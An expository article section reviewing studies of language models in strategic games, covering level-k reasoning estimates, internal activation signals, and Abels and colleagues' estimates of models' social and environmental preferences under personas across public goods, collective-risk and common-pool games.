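Suppose an opponent plays rock, paper and scissors in that order 90 percent of the time. It plays each move equally often, so the overall frequencies don't help, but a record of what follows each move makes it easy to predict. The program for people stores the value of each move after each combination of the two players' previous moves, so it can still learn to win, but it should take longer. In the experiment, people eventually won about as often as the Gemini models and GPT-5.1 against the simpler opponents, but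 they took longer to reach that level.

Wang and colleagues describe the programs as hypotheses about behavior, not as confirmed accounts of how the players decide. Many programs predicted nearly equally well, so the choice among them depended on how much accuracy the researchers would give up for simplicity. The study also compares one program fitted to 411 people with programs fitted to single models. If some people tracked one pattern and others tracked another, a simple program might describe the group best even though many individuals used more complex rules.

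### How many steps ahead?

All of these programs predict the opponent from its past moves without considering that the opponent may be predicting them too. Game theorists call this level-1 reasoning. In the standard version for games played once, a level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player chooses the best response to a level-0 opponent, and a level-2 player chooses the best response to a level-1 opponent. In this game, the first number is the player's payoff and the second is the opponent's:

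| | Opponent chooses Left | Opponent chooses Right |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Top | 4, 1 | 2, 3 |
| Player chooses Bottom | 1, 2 | 3, 4 |

A level-1 player chooses Top because it yields 3 on average against a random opponent, while Bottom yields 2. A level-2 player notices that Right is always better for the opponent, so it chooses Bottom.

*The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models* (Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea, 2026) estimated levels for four models from their choices in all 144 games in which each player ranks the four outcomes from 1 to 4 without ties. Using every such game reduces the influence of famous ones like the prisoner's dilemma. It combined the levels with a logit rule and compared the models with people who had played the same games. People, Llama 3.1 and two versions of Qwen2.5 were all near level 1. GPT-OSS, which writes out its reasoning before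 it answers, was at 2.07.

The estimate of 2.07 doesn't show that GPT-OSS reasoned in two steps. A rival model, in which each player expects opponents to come from a mix of lower levels, predicted GPT-OSS's choices in new games slightly better. In the example above, Bottom is both the level-2 choice and the equilibrium choice, so a language model that had learned to look for equilibria would also choose it. The estimates also use the rank of each player's own payoff as their utility, which leaves out any concern for the other player.

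Researchers can also examine a language model's internal activity while it chooses, which gives them evidence that choices alone can't provide. In all four models, Ferraz and colleagues found signals of how strongly the payoffs favored one of the player's actions, but they couldn't detect the opponent's incentive in any of the models.

The original Qwen2.5 model and a version trained further to follow instructions made almost identical choices. When an internal signal was stronger, the instruction-trained version made the theoretically recommended choice about 5 percentage points more often, even after the researchers accounted for the actual payoffs. The original model showed no such relationship, and observing more games could not have revealed this difference.

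### Estimating preferences and mistakes together

Early studies of models' preferences used decisions that nobody else could respond to. Abels and colleagues report that in revealed-preference tests, including the 2023 study of GPT mentioned earlier, models' choices were substantially consistent but also depended on context. Cook and colleagues (2026) used dictator-style choices to estimate models' inequity aversion. Abels and colleagues tested whether preferences measured this way predict behavior in games by giving the same models both kinds of task.

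The researchers used three games of one to five rounds. In each round, the model and a scripted partner received 10 tokens and chose a number from 0 to 10. In a public goods game, the number was the player's contribution. In a collective-risk game, the players could lose some or all of the tokens they had kept if their joint contribution fell below a threshold. In a common-pool game, the number was the effort a player put into extracting a shared resource, which could collapse if the players took too much. Choices also affected an environmental outcome, which the researchers reported to the players but didn't add to their earnings.

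If X is the model's total payoff, Y the partner's and E the environmental outcome, the utility function is

U = (1/10) × {m × [(1 − a)X + aY] − q × |X − Y| + g × E}.

Here m is the weight on the two players' payoffs, a is the partner's share of that weight, q is the dislike of inequality, and g is the weight on the environment. A negative q means the model prefers inequality. The researchers require m + |q| + g = 1 to fix the scale, because choices reveal only a and the ratios q/m and g/m.

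This formula also restricts what the estimates can show about inequity aversion. If we leave out the environment and write k for q/m, the weight on the partner's payoff is a + k when the language model is ahead and a − k when it is behind. In the Fehr-Schmidt model, β is then a + k and α is k − a. Since a can't be negative, β is never lower than α, and any altruism makes it higher than α. The formula therefore can't describe a language model that dislikes being behind but doesn't mind being ahead, like the behindness-averse students in Zurich.

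The rest of the method allows for imperfect decisions. The probability of each choice is

(1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × P(planning ahead) + ω × P(this round only)] + ε/11,

where ω is the chance that the model considers only the current round. With probability ε, it picks one of the 11 numbers at random. Both probabilities in the brackets follow the logit rule, with an additional tendency to repeat or avoid the previous choice. The planning part also includes a discount factor.

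As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a farsighted selfish player can look like a shortsighted altruist. Suppose that each contributed token returns 0.6 tokens to the contributor and 0.9 to the partner, and that the partner copies the model's previous contribution. A selfish player who plans ahead contributes tokens in every round except the last, because they lose 0.4 tokens on each one now but gain 0.9 in the next round. If a is above 0.31, an altruist who considers only the current round contributes the same amounts in those rounds but also contributes in the last one.

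Abels and colleagues varied the situations to separate the motives. In the collective-risk game, for example, a selfish player benefits from contributing five tokens to reach the threshold if missing it carries a 90 percent chance of losing everything they kept, but not if it carries a 10 percent chance of losing a quarter of it. In some public goods games, contributing helped the partner but harmed the environment.

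The researchers tested Google's Gemma 4 31B, Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B. Each model played 500 versions of each game, 100 of them ten times and the rest once. The repetitions helped distinguish inconsistent choices from consistent ones that the utility function couldn't explain. The prompt specified the partner's rule exactly, so the researchers didn't have to estimate the model's beliefs about the partner.

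### Generous answers and selfish play

The same models also completed 15 preference tests with 220 decisions in total. Ten of the tests came from earlier research and five were new. The decisions included the 39 dictator choices from the Zurich experiment, as well as choices between tokens for the model and tokens for environmental causes. The researchers estimated the same weights from these tests and from the games.

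When the prompt didn't say what to value, the tests and games produced very different results. In the tests, all three models weighted their own payoff and the recipient's about equally, so a was about one half, but in every game a was close to zero. The weight on the environment was high in the tests and much lower in the games, and the weight on inequality was close to zero in both.

A model with an a of 0.5 would give up one token whenever the other person gained more than one, while a model with an a of 0.05 would do so only if the other person gained more than 19. Because inequality had almost no weight in the tests, their results imply a β of about 0.5 and an α of about −0.5, whereas the average α for people is positive.

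Poor planning can't explain the gap. Abels and colleagues used the test results to predict choices in the last round of each game, when there were no later rounds to plan for. All three models earned more for themselves in every game than predicted. The difference was especially large for Muse Glimmer and Qwen in the public goods game, where they kept much more and left their partners with much less.

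The models may have different priorities when another player's choices affect the outcome, but the two kinds of task also differed in other ways. A partner who follows an announced rule may seem more like a computer than a person, and people in Houser and Kurzban's experiment gave less to computers. Environmental tokens went to a stated cause in the tests, but changed an abstract environmental score in the games. Testing whether it matters that the partner seems like a computer would require games that differ only in how the prompt describes the partner.

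### Telling a model what to value

The researchers then wrote 24 personas, each of which described in words what the model should care about. For 23 of them, they could compare the estimated weights with intended values. The table averages the estimates across models and personas with the same intended value:

| Weight | Intended | Estimated from games | Estimated from tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's share (a) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
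| Partner's share (a) | 1 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Dislike of inequality (q) | −1 | −0.99 | −0.97 |
| Dislike of inequality (q) | −0.5 | −0.27 | −0.34 |
| Dislike of inequality (q) | 1 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Players' payoffs (m) | 1/3 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Players' payoffs (m) | 1/2 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Players' payoffs (m) | 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Environment (g) | 0 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Environment (g) | 1 | 0.76 | 0.95 |

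Models instructed to care only about the partner's payoff nearly always did so, so an inability to help doesn't explain their selfish play without instructions. But in the games, instructions meant to produce a weight of one third on the players' payoffs led to almost the same estimate as instructions meant to produce a weight of one half.

The average estimated weight on the environment combines very different results across games. When the instructions put all the weight on the environment, the estimate was 0.99 in the collective-risk game and 0.88 in the public goods game, but only 0.42 in the common-pool game. In that game, taking less of the resource could both protect the environment and raise the model's own earnings, so some choices fit either motive. The method also starts by assuming an average weight of one third, which affects the estimate more when the choices contain little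 information.

To check whether these differences were real, Abels and colleagues predicted choices in versions of the games they had left out of the estimation. Their full model predicted these choices better than a model that fixed the preferences at the intended values and estimated only the mistakes, and better than one that estimated the preferences but assumed nearly perfect planning and choice. The estimated preferences therefore contain information that the instructions alone don't provide, although the formula may still describe the language models' motives incorrectly.

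### Using one game to predict another

The researchers also used all the parameters estimated in one game, without adjusting them, to predict choices in another. These predictions were usually at least as accurate as those of a benchmark that used the persona's intended preferences and assumed almost perfect decisions. The main exceptions were predictions of Qwen's choices in the common-pool game, and predictions of Muse Glimmer's choices in the public goods game based on its common-pool play. Estimates from the collective-risk game transferred best.

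Part of this advantage arises because the benchmark assumes that agents make almost no mistakes, so one unexpected choice can greatly worsen its score when researchers evaluate the predicted probabilities. Comparing how often each method's most likely choice was correct is fairer, though the transferred estimates still included planning errors and habits as well as preferences. A stricter benchmark would combine the intended preferences with the mistakes estimated in the other game.

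Preference estimates were also strongly correlated across games, often more strongly than with the tests. This consistency looks much better than what Blanco and colleagues found in people, but the personas ranged from complete selfishness to complete concern for someone else, and differences that large are easy to detect in any game. The correlations show that instructions had similar effects in different games, but they provide little evidence about whether a model without instructions has stable preferences.

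The games were also short, and every partner followed a rule that the model knew. With an unfamiliar partner, researchers using this method could mistake a model's pessimism about the partner for selfishness. Abels and colleagues used only one wording for each game and persona, so we can't tell how much the estimates depend on the wording. Researchers could measure this by paraphrasing each situation several ways and comparing the differences between wordings with the differences between models.
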